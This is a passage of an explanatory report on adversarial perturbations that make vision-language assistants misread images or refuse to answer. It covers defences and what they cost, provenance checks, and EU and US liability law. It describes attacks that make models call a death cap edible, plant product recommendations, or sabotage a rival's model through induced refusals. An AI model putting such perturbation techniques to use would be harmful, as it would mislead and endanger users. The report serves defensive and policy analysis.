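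Earlier defences have mostly failed once attackers adapted to them. Zhang and colleagues, who misled Grok about the death cap, cite three reviews of defences for image models. Attacks in the first review evaded all ten detection methods examined. Those in the second broke seven of nine defences from a leading conference in 2018, and those in the third broke all 13 defences tested. Zhang and colleagues expect VLMs to stay vulnerable in the near future. They add that even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, a poster could still try several images in private. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one works would be 64%.

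### Training the model to withstand perturbations

Adversarial training exposes a model to perturbed images and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(M_\theta(x+\delta,\, q),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct answer to question $q$ about image $x$. The inner part searches for the perturbation that does the most damage, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. Every training step includes a small attack, so training takes a lot of compute.

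In a simpler version, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5's projector and language model on 50 image-question pairs that already carried refusal perturbations, and left the encoder unchanged. More examples might not have helped much, because if the encoder's output no longer represents the picture, the later parts of the model can do little to correct for it. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA adversarially with its ordinary CLIP encoder, it got worse at everything. Its accuracy on questions about unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the strongest attack still reduced its accuracy to zero.

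A provider therefore has to start with a hardened encoder. One well-known method, FARE, retrains CLIP to resist perturbations while keeping its embeddings close to the original ones, so that developers can swap it into an existing VLM. Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness limits the protection it can give. They used an encoder trained on perturbed images from the start, with a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, and then trained LLaVA around it. The table shows results at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions, and higher is better.

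| Encoder in LLaVA | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.5% | 0% | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoder hardened from the start | 51.9% | 25.9% | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| The same, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 49.4% | 30.2% | 92.1 | 43.5 |

The attacker had full access to each hardened model, so these figures already account for an attacker who knows the defence. They are a clear improvement on zero, but the attack still spoils about two-fifths of the answers that the best-protected version would otherwise get right. The attack in the table only tries to make answers wrong. When the researchers tried to plant a chosen caption, they succeeded nearly every time with ordinary CLIP and usually with FARE at 8/255, but mostly failed with their own two versions.

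Hardening can also make a model worse at reading text. On questions about text in unaltered images, accuracy fell from 42.9% with ordinary CLIP to 31.0% with FARE, and to 39.0% with the encoder hardened from the start. This is worrying because reading the text sometimes kept commercial assistants from mistaking one person or medicine for another.

Other recent work reduces the performance lost to hardening by smaller amounts. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports caption scores about two points higher than FARE's and accuracy on questions about one percentage point higher. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) introduces a method that keeps 64% to 67% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 49% to 56% for earlier hardened encoders with similar protection. Those figures are for sorting images into categories, which is easier than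 answering open questions about them.

### Comparing answers to reworded questions

A provider can also vary the question instead of the image. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, which shows an image classifier many noisy copies of a picture and picks the most common label. That method comes with a mathematical guarantee for small enough perturbations, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the guarantee typically covers only changes even smaller than those people fail to see. Shao and colleagues point out that free-text answers are also harder to count than labels.

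*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to reword the user's question five times and split each version into three simple questions. For a photo of a man in a T-shirt and jeans, these might include "Which garment is most prominent?" and "Where is it?" The VLM answers all 15 questions, and the program combines the answers and takes a vote. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on perturbed images from 45% to 75% at a perturbation budget of 2/255, and from 39% to 72% at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

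The researchers also attacked the method with perturbations computed to work on average over many rewordings of the question, many ways of splitting it, or both. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%. The attack using both was the weakest of the three, although it should match the defence best. It may have sampled too few combinations, in which case an attacker who sampled more could do better.

The method also improved commercial models' accuracy on images perturbed to mislead LLaVA, for example from 81% to 90% for GPT-5 and from 82% to 88% for Claude. These gains may have little to do with the perturbation. Xu and colleagues give no results for the same models on unaltered images, and in a separate test of identifying objects, their method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on unaltered images from 63% to 76%.

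Rewording should work best when the perturbation depends on the question. It probably helps less when a photo of a death cap has been perturbed so that its embedding matches that of an oyster mushroom, since the model would take it for an oyster mushroom for all 15 questions. Xu and colleagues tested two attacks that move an image's embedding towards a chosen target, AttackVLM and AnyAttack. Their method raised accuracy by only two to five percentage points, but these attacks had also lowered it less. They report no test of induced refusals. MLLM-Refusal's perturbations may survive rewording, because they already cover fifty guessed questions.

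### The price of protecting every image

Suppose an assistant answers a million questions about images, and 100 of the images carry a perturbation like MLLM-Refusal's. These two numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real share. If the provider cleans every image with two steps of DiffPure, accuracy on the 999,900 unaltered images falls from 92% to 78%. The provider would then add about 140,000 wrong answers to prevent at most 100 refusals.

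The benefit is even smaller when measured in correct answers. LLaVA-1.5 answered 3% of questions about perturbed images correctly, and cleaning could raise this to 78% at best, a gain of 75 answers. The provider would cause almost 1,900 errors for every correct answer it regained. Cleaning every image increases the total number of correct answers only if

$$p\,(a_1 - a_p) > (1-p)\,(a_0 - a_1)$$

where $p$ is the share of perturbed images, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the accuracies on unaltered images without and with cleaning, and $a_p$ is the accuracy on perturbed images without cleaning. With 0.92, 0.78 and 0.03, $p$ has to exceed about 16%, or roughly one image in six.

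The same calculation for other countermeasures gives smaller losses. The underlying tests used different questions and models, so the comparison is rough.

| Countermeasure, applied to every image | Change in wrong answers per million unaltered images |
|---|---|
| DiffPure, two steps | 140,000 more |
| Random noise, as Shao and colleagues measured it | 120,000 more |
| FARE encoder | 60,000 more |
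| Encoder hardened from the start | 26,000 more |
| Rewording and voting | From 9,000 fewer to 7,000 more |

The drawback of rewording is the time it takes. In one test, it raised the time per answer from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds, which adds 127 days of computing over a million answers. If DiffPure's 13.07% increase applied to the same 4.5 seconds, it would add about a week. The fastest variant of rewording takes 5.5 seconds per answer but protects less well.

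A better purifier would help, but to break even in this example it would have to lower accuracy on unaltered images by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Cleaning only suspicious images looks more promising. If a detector caught 90 of the 100 perturbed images and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, cleaning the flagged images would cause about 1,400 wrong answers on some 10,000 unaltered images and regain about 68 correct answers on the perturbed ones. To break even at that detection rate, the detector could flag only about one unaltered image in 2,000.

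A provider may not need a detector to deal with refusals, because it could clean the image only after the model refuses and then ask again. Users who got a good answer the first time would keep it. If the model refuses 1% of ordinary requests, the provider would make about 10,000 second attempts per million requests. However, people with harmful requests would also get a second attempt, and cleaning might hide whatever made the model refuse. This approach can't help with false answers, because there is no refusal to prompt a second attempt.

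More serious harms would also change the result. Saving one person from eating a death cap may be worth thousands of wrong answers about the colour of a wall. But cleaning would also cause some errors on serious questions. If one question in a thousand is about whether something is safe to eat, about 140 of the 140,000 additional wrong answers would be about food. A provider that wants extra protection for such questions would probably do better to use the slower method on them than to accept lower accuracy, provided that method works against misread images.

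### What platforms can check and limit

A platform can scan an image once, when it is uploaded, instead of every time a user asks about it. Malik and colleagues found that adding noise moved the embeddings of perturbed images much further than those of unaltered ones, so a scanner could measure this movement and flag unusually sensitive images. But a poster who knows about the scanner could look for a perturbation that stays stable under noise. False alarms are also as much of a problem for platforms as for providers. With the detector imagined above, fewer than 1% of flagged images would be perturbed.

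A detector would flag family photos protected with ImageProtector as well as images perturbed by an attacker. A platform that deleted flagged images would punish people for protecting their privacy, so warning the assistant or its users would be safer.

For well-known pictures, the platform could look for an older copy. Software that matches near-identical images may recognise a perturbed photo of the moon landing, since the change is small, and the assistant could then process an archived copy instead. This wouldn't help with a new photo of a mushroom, which has no older copy, and the person posting an image might be able to mislead the matching software too.

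Zhang and colleagues also recommend measures that don't depend on finding the perturbation. If such attacks start to appear in practice, platforms could limit the spread of assistants' replies or label them as possibly manipulated. They could also help circulate retractions when a reply is found to be false. These measures don't reduce the assistant's accuracy, and they also work for ordinary errors.

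The researchers did not test these measures, and each has a weakness. A label on every reply doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones. Limiting the spread of replies also limits the correct ones, including those that debunk a false claim. A retraction comes after people have read the reply, and on X few disputed posts get even a visible correction from other users. A retraction would work best if the platform sent it directly to the people who saw the reply.

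### What a signature can prove about an image

Signed provenance can show whether a file has changed since somebody signed it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a record of how the image was made and edited. The record contains a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents, and a digital signature. Anyone with suitable software can compute the hash again, and if even one pixel has changed, it will no longer match the hash in the record.

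If a news agency signs a photo and a poster perturbs it, the altered copy fails the signature check. Knowing how the check works doesn't help the poster, who would need the agency's secret signing key to pass it. Defenses that add noise to images or purify them aren't secure against a poster who knows how they work.

The signature proves much less about images from strangers. The poster can delete the record, and since most images online have none, a missing record is no reason for suspicion. The poster can also perturb a photo before signing it. The signature is still valid, because it confirms only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Even a photo signed inside the camera may show a screen or a print instead of a real scene.

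Ordinary platform compression also changes the file, so it no longer matches the original hash. A platform would have to check the signature at upload, keep the record and sign its own compressed version. Zhang and colleagues mention research on cryptographic checks that tie an image to the device that took it. Some of these checks are meant to prove that only permitted edits, such as resizing, have been made since. A perturbation would not be a permitted edit, so this could solve the problem for signed photos, but the researchers call this solution hypothetical.

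### Whether people notice the perturbation

If people could see perturbations, they could protect themselves by ignoring the assistant's answer. There is little evidence on whether they can, and most of it is researchers' opinions about their own images. Zhang and colleagues judged that the change in their images was sometimes barely noticeable and sometimes more apparent, even at the same perturbation budget. However, they used a budget of only 4/255 for their example of a barely noticeable change, the Apple Watch photo. Their example of a more apparent change is the screenshot of a news article about a dead actor.

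They also suspect that perturbations have to be fairly strong to work on many different models, which fits their failures with faces at 4/255. If they are right, the perturbations that threaten users of ChatGPT or Grok are easier to see than those that work on only one open model. But they made little effort to hide the changes, and someone posting an image could choose a target that looks more like the original.

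AI models can sometimes detect the noise in a perturbed image and still be misled by it. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a portrait of a woman next to a perturbed copy whose embedding matched that of a man, and Claude described two people of different genders. Grok and ChatGPT also described the pictures as showing different people. When asked, all three could pick out the manipulated picture. But picking the noisier of two pictures is much easier than judging one alone, so this doesn't show that an assistant could reliably warn its users.

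The same applies to people, who normally see only the perturbed copy, often on a small screen and after the platform has compressed it. Even someone who notices grain on a photo has little reason to connect it with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues add that an attack can succeed even when some people notice it, because a seller needs only some customers to believe the assistant.

### What users can do

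A user can ask the assistant to describe the picture before asking for advice. If it describes an Apple Watch and the user sees candy, the mistake is obvious. A longer answer may also reveal the mistake by naming the wrong object. Neither helps when the user relies on the assistant to identify the object. Someone who can't tell a death cap from an oyster mushroom won't notice that the description is wrong.

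Asking the same question again helps little. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, sampling several answers to one question and taking the most common one raised accuracy on perturbed images only from 45% to 49%, far less than rewording and splitting the question did. Shao and colleagues found that repeating a question in the same chat lowered the refusal rate by less than five percentage points when the poster had guessed the question or its topic. Warning the model that somebody may have tampered with the image doesn't help much either. Malik and colleagues found that such warnings gave ordinary LLaVA only marginal gains against a strong attack.

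When a perturbed image makes an assistant refuse to answer, switching to another assistant is a good solution, since MLLM-Refusal's perturbations almost never worked on models they didn't target. But asking a second assistant is an unreliable way to check a suspicious answer, because one image can mislead several assistants in the same way, as the perturbed photo of Roaccutane did.

Another copy of the image helps only if it comes from the unperturbed original. A screenshot may not be enough, because Zhang and colleagues found that screenshots of their images still misled reverse image search. A product photo from the manufacturer is safer than one from an unknown seller. Shao and colleagues suggest using images from trusted sources, but they note that a trusted company may have a motive of its own. Many people trust Meta as a platform, for example, but it also develops AI models and could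 in theory sabotage its rivals' models.

Users who want to check an answer elsewhere are better off searching in their own words than with the image, because a reverse image search starts from the same altered pixels. For example, they can look up a historical event by name to verify a photo of it, or type the name printed on a medicine's package.

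## What law and terms of service say about responsibility

A user harmed by a perturbed image could seek compensation from the provider, the platform or the poster. None of the court rulings below concerns such an image, and the legal commentary on them mentions no ruling that does. Applying the laws discussed here to perturbed images therefore requires inference.

### When an assistant counts as a defective product

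The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Earlier products remain under a directive from 1985. An older assistant can come under the new rules if an update modifies it substantially, because the law then treats it as a new product. Replacing the underlying model might count as a substantial modification if it created new risks that the company had not foreseen.

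The Directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and expressly covers AI systems. It also covers free services that a company offers as part of its business. Open-source software published outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A shop that runs its assistant on a volunteer project's model would therefore be responsible for that model's weaknesses.

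A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and whether it meets safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A security vulnerability can itself make a product defective.

If someone in France eats a death cap after an assistant misreads a perturbed photo, their injury counts as damage. But they also have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

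The user could argue that people predictably ask assistants about food, and that researchers have known about perturbations for more than a decade. A notice that the assistant can make mistakes would not be enough to defeat the claim, since under the Directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider could reply that the public doesn't expect a general assistant to identify mushrooms reliably, and that no known defence stops a determined attacker.

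Manufacturers are not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would probably fail here, because it doesn't cover a defect that could be discovered but has no good repair. A court might still consider the lack of a good repair when deciding how much safety people can expect.

The provider can also argue that the user was harmed by information, which is not a product under the Directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the older directive to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could compare its assistant's answer to that advice. The user would reply that the defect is in the software that misread the photo, and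 that the false answer is only its result. The new Directive does not apply yet, so no court has decided between these arguments.

Users should find it easier to prove their case than under the old rules. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect, or its role in causing the harm, is likely. The Directive lists machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require users to explain how an AI system works.

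Under Article 13 of the Directive, the provider, as manufacturer, can't reduce its liability by blaming the poster if a defect in the assistant also contributed to the damage. The Directive gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The provider could try to recover the compensation from the poster under national law. This rule helps the user only if the assistant was defective, so most of the dispute would be about the defect.

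A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was negligent. Eating a wild mushroom because a chatbot said it was safe may well be negligent, especially if the answer came with a warning. The warning could therefore limit the provider's liability, even though it can't make a defective product safe.

### Losses that the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property or data.

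| What happens | Main loss | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A user eats a death cap that the assistant called edible | Injury | Yes, if the user proves a defect and its causal role |
| The assistant refuses a harmless question | Time | No |
| A shopping agent buys a worthless watch | Money | No |
| A planted recommendation leads a user to buy shares that lose value | Money | No |
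| A false alarm costs a photographer a business account | Income and professional data | No |
| A false alarm leads a service to delete private family photos | Private data | Possibly |

A refusal alone therefore gives the user no claim. The user could have one if the refusal led to an injury, for example because the assistant wouldn't read a medicine label in an emergency, but would have to show that people are entitled to expect an answer. That would be easier with an app sold for checking medicines, since courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so.

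Deleted photos are a harder case. The Directive protects private data unless the owner can recover it for free. But the provider would argue that it closed the account deliberately under its rules, and that no defective product destroyed the photos. The user could answer that the guard model was the defective product and that its false alarm caused the deletion.

People can still sue under national contract or negligence law for losses the Directive doesn't cover, but they would usually have to show that the provider broke a promise or failed to take reasonable care.

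### The AI Act's duty to resist adversarial examples

The EU's AI Act mentions this kind of attack by name. Its cybersecurity rule, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires certain systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the article defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A perturbed mushroom photo fits this definition well. An induced refusal probably fits too, since it changes the output and the model has no good reason to refuse.

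Article 15 binds only high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants, assess people's credit, or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A general assistant that answers questions about photos is usually not high-risk. The rule would matter if, for example, a bank used a VLM to assess loan applicants from scanned documents and an applicant perturbed one of them.

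The rule does not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have until August 2030 to comply.

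The rule sets no perturbation budget or maximum error rate, so it is also unclear how much resistance it requires. The measures only have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in the Act's provisions on these subjects and offers its analysis as a basis for technical standards. Even the best-protected version of LLaVA described earlier answered far fewer questions correctly under attack, so a regulator could call it compliant or defective depending on the threshold such standards set.

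The large assistants are more likely to come under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which by default include models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, providers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Adversarial testing here covers any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, including jailbreaks, so a provider could test extensively without generating any perturbed images.

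The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. A perturbation that made several leading assistants call genuine election photos fake might meet that test, but a poisoned image that misled one user would not.

Violating the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act does not itself entitle victims to damages. It can still help them claim damages under the product liability Directive, which presumes that a product is defective if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 15 applies, someone harmed by a high-risk system could invoke this presumption by showing that the system violated that article.

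### What platforms must do about a perturbed image

A platform that only carries the image falls under different rules, which the AI Act leaves in place. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, a company that stores users' content is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access to it. Article 8 bars any general duty to monitor what users upload, so the DSA does not require X or Amazon to scan every photo for perturbations.

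A perturbed image also isn't automatically illegal. No general rule forbids changing the pixels of one's own photo, and people use ImageProtector to protect their privacy. An image could be illegal because of its purpose, for example if a seller uses it to deceive customers, but even then the platform would have to know about it to be responsible.

Anyone can report suspected illegal content under Article 16. A report counts as giving the platform knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Reporting that Grok gives a strange answer about a photo would hardly be enough, because the photo looks ordinary and Grok also makes mistakes on unperturbed images. A report with the original image and repeated tests of both versions would be stronger, but most users don't have the original.

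Users in the EU have better protection against mistaken suspensions. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspends an account over supposedly illegal or forbidden content to give its reasons. Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which may not be fully automated. If Instagram suspended a European photographer over a false alarm, it therefore could not leave the complaint to an AI assistant alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision is not binding.

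These complaint rights apply only to services that distribute users' content to the public, with an exception for small companies. A private chat with an assistant or a private photo archive usually doesn't qualify. Someone who loses a cloud account may be told why but have no right to use the platform complaint procedure. These rules probably don't apply when a guard blocks a single request without restricting the account.

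Articles 34 and 35 also require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including risks to public health, elections and fundamental rights. They must also consider how people might deliberately manipulate the service. In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The investigation concerned sexualised images, but the same duty could cover perturbed images that make Grok give false answers in public threads.

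### Section 230 and the assistant's own words

In the United States, the main protection for platforms is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". If a user posts a perturbed photo on X, Section 230 would probably protect X against most claims for carrying it. That protection may not apply if X recommends the photo. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a review of the case law by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that a federal appeals court denied TikTok protection in 2024 for recommending a dangerous challenge to a child. Other appeals courts had protected recommendations.

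Lawyers disagree about whether the section protects an assistant's own answers. Opponents of protection argue that the provider is the speaker because the model writes the answer, according to Reason's summary. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a hearing, GZERO Media reports, but his remark was not a ruling. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law in 2023 to exclude generative AI from the protection, but Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked it.

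On the other side, providers can argue that an assistant only processes what other people have written or uploaded. Crowell & Moring considers the question open. The nearest rulings are about Meta's advertising tools. In *Forrest* and *Bouck*, a federal court in California treated it as a question of fact whether Meta had contributed too much to the adverts to keep its Section 230 protection. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 early in a case when a plaintiff alleges that an AI tool materially contributed to unlawful content.

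Responsibility for an assistant's answer about a perturbed image might depend on the type of attack. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If the assistant mistakes a death cap for an oyster mushroom, the model has written all the text about eating it, and the poster has supplied only the image, so the assistant's provider would be at least partly responsible for the answer. If the perturbation makes the model output a message the poster chose, such as the GameStop recommendation, the assistant's provider has a better argument that the message came from somebody else.

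False alarms by a guard are different, because Section 230 also protects moderation. According to Crowell & Moring, the court in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) found that a website does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate content. If X suspended an account over a perturbed photo, a user in California would therefore have a much weaker position than one in France, who could demand reasons and have a complaint decided by more than software alone.

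### How courts have treated false answers and disclaimers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible in February 2024 for its chatbot's advice. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

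Like Moffatt, the death-cap user relied on an answer and suffered for it. But Air Canada's chatbot was wrong about the company's own policy, which Air Canada could easily have checked, whereas a model provider can't check a stranger's mushroom. The Moffatt decision also comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts.

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but relied on ordinary defamation law, arguing that nobody could reasonably have understood the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors, and the journalist did not believe the claim or publish it. The court also found that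 OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters had suffered no damage.

Disclaimers helped OpenAI in that case partly because the reader had been sceptical. They would help less if the user had believed the answer and acted on it. Perturbed images work by making a false answer look trustworthy, so the most harmful cases would usually resemble Moffatt's more than Walters's.

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims from its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The summaries had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, and the court held Google directly liable (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). It treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users should check the facts themselves (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's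 AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google also could not rely on the DSA's protection for hosts (The Next Web, *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*).

The reasoning would fit the case of a person whom an assistant defames because of a perturbed image. In the misreading experiments, models named Elon Musk as the subject of an article about a drug arrest. If Grok said this publicly in Germany, Musk would not have to show that he had accepted or ignored any warning, because he would be the person defamed, not the user. But the Munich decision is a preliminary injunction, which other courts don't have to follow. It also does not settle what happens when an outsider has deliberately caused the error. Google says its summaries are meant to "reflect" what is already on the web.

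In a similar American case, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025, alleging that an AI Overview contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts because of what they found through Google. The case was still pending in February 2026. If it goes to trial, it could test how American courts treat a false AI answer that people believed and that cost a business money.

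In the American case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and publishers have no general duty to check them. The court added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product. A provider would cite the ruling on books to argue that it isn't liable, while a poisoned user would cite the remark about software to argue that it is. Families have since brought product liability claims against chatbot companies. The Institute for Security and Technology describes one against Character Technologies, in which a teenager's family argued that the chatbot was defectively designed, to avoid the question of whether its output was speech.

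### What users accept when they sign up

The companies' terms place most of the risk on users. The table summarises versions published in 2024 and 2025. The companies revise their terms often and use different ones in Europe, so a user in a dispute would need the version that applied to them at the time.

| Terms | Accuracy | Uploaded content | Most the company says it will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
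| OpenAI, December 2024 | Users should not treat answers as their only source of facts | The user is responsible | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Users should confirm answers independently | The user is responsible | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater |
| Google, May 2024, United States | Users should not rely on generated content for medical, legal or financial advice | The user needs the necessary rights | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
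| X, November 2024, for people who use Grok there | X does not guarantee that content is accurate | The user is responsible | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater |

xAI has its own terms for people who use Grok directly. They warn that answers may contain "hallucinations" or misrepresent real people and facts.

Under these terms, someone who pays OpenAI $20 a month and loses $5,000 on shares bought because of a perturbed image could recover at most $240. Anthropic's limit for a subscription at the same price would be $120.

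Such limits don't always hold. The Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to an injured person by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a successful claim under the Directive for mushroom poisoning. Under EU consumer law, a court can also strike out a clause that excludes liability for a customer's death or injury. The caps matter most for purely financial losses, which the Directive doesn't cover. They don't bind outsiders such as the Munich publishers, who were not suing as Google's customers.

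The clauses on uploaded content are aimed mainly at copyright infringement and illegal material. They make users responsible for photos with perturbations they can't see, but a harmless photo of a van breaks no law. Google's terms are more relevant because they forbid disrupting its services through "adversarial prompting", which, read literally, could describe what a perturbed image does. An innocent user would have a good defence, since whoever posted the image designed the attack, but an automated filter can't consider that defence, so a person would have to hear the user's explanation.

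### Rules about instructions in images

Some companies also publish rules for how their models should treat content from untrusted sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that instructions in images, attachments and search results have no authority by default, so the model should treat those instructions as information. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) has a similar rule for documents, search results and other material that enters a conversation. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but not obey them.

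Google and xAI have addressed the problem mainly as a security matter. In June 2025 Google described layered protections for Gemini, including filters and user confirmation requests, against instructions hidden in emails, documents and calendar invitations. xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 reports a test of whether planted instructions can take control of the model.

These rules work for an image that contains the words "recommend this product", provided the model recognises the words as an instruction from a stranger. They don't address misreading. A perturbed photo of a death cap contains no instruction, so a model can follow every rule about untrusted content and still describe it as an oyster mushroom. The rules also don't help much against images that slant an answer, because those images contain no sentence the model could identify and ignore.

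The difference could matter in court. If a model obeyed hidden text, a user could cite the provider's published rule against doing so as evidence of how the provider expected the model to behave. If the model misidentified a mushroom, no published rule would apply, and the user would have to rely on general promises of accuracy, which the terms of service mostly disclaim.

### Whether the poster could be liable

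The person who posts a perturbed image is the obvious person to blame, and no special law is needed for the worst harms. Someone who perturbs a photo of a death cap so that people will eat the mushroom could be guilty of ordinary offences such as causing bodily harm. The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to the poster, since the content of a media file is not a product.

The law is less clear on sabotage of a rival's model. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Damage includes any impairment to the availability of a system or of information. A prosecutor could argue that MLLM-Refusal fits, because the poster sends data designed to make the rival's model withhold answers. The defence would say that the model is unchanged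 and works normally on the next photo, and that an innocent user uploaded the file with permission. A company suing under this law must usually also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which might be difficult if only a few users saw a refusal.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act forbids unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a computer or to hinder access to a program or data. Posting a picture on one's own social media account is normally authorised, so a prosecutor would have to focus on the picture's later effect on the rival's computers. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems sets a higher bar, because the interference must seriously hinder or interrupt a system's functioning. A model's refusal to answer questions about a handful of photos would probably not meet it.

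Unfair-competition law fits better when the saboteur is a business competitor. Germany's Act against Unfair Competition forbids companies from deliberately obstructing competitors, and spreading images altered so that a rival's assistant refuses to process them looks like a clear example. In the United States, the rival could sue for interference with its business relationships, but it would have to show that it lost customers or other business. False-advertising law fits less well, because the rival's own model produces the refusal and the saboteur never makes a false statement about the rival.

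When a seller perturbs a product photo, the act is closer to ordinary consumer fraud. EU law bans commercial practices that mislead the average consumer, and US law bans deceptive practices in general. The seller could object that the photo shows the real watch and that it deceived no human. That objection is weak if a shopping assistant then tells a customer that the watch is a premium product, because the customer is then deceived. It is stronger if an agent buys the watch without telling the customer anything.

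Some people who post perturbed images might also be liable under contract. A saboteur who tests images on a rival's assistant from a private account has accepted that company's terms, and OpenAI's, for example, forbid users to interfere with or disrupt its services. Someone who posts images elsewhere without ever opening an account hasn't agreed to those terms.

All these claims depend on intent. MLLM-Refusal and ImageProtector use the same formula, so a saboteur can say he only wanted to protect his photos, and the image alone would be poor evidence against him. A court would need to know who computed the perturbation, which models that person targeted and whether they excluded their own model, and that information is on the poster's computer.

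## How responsibility should be divided

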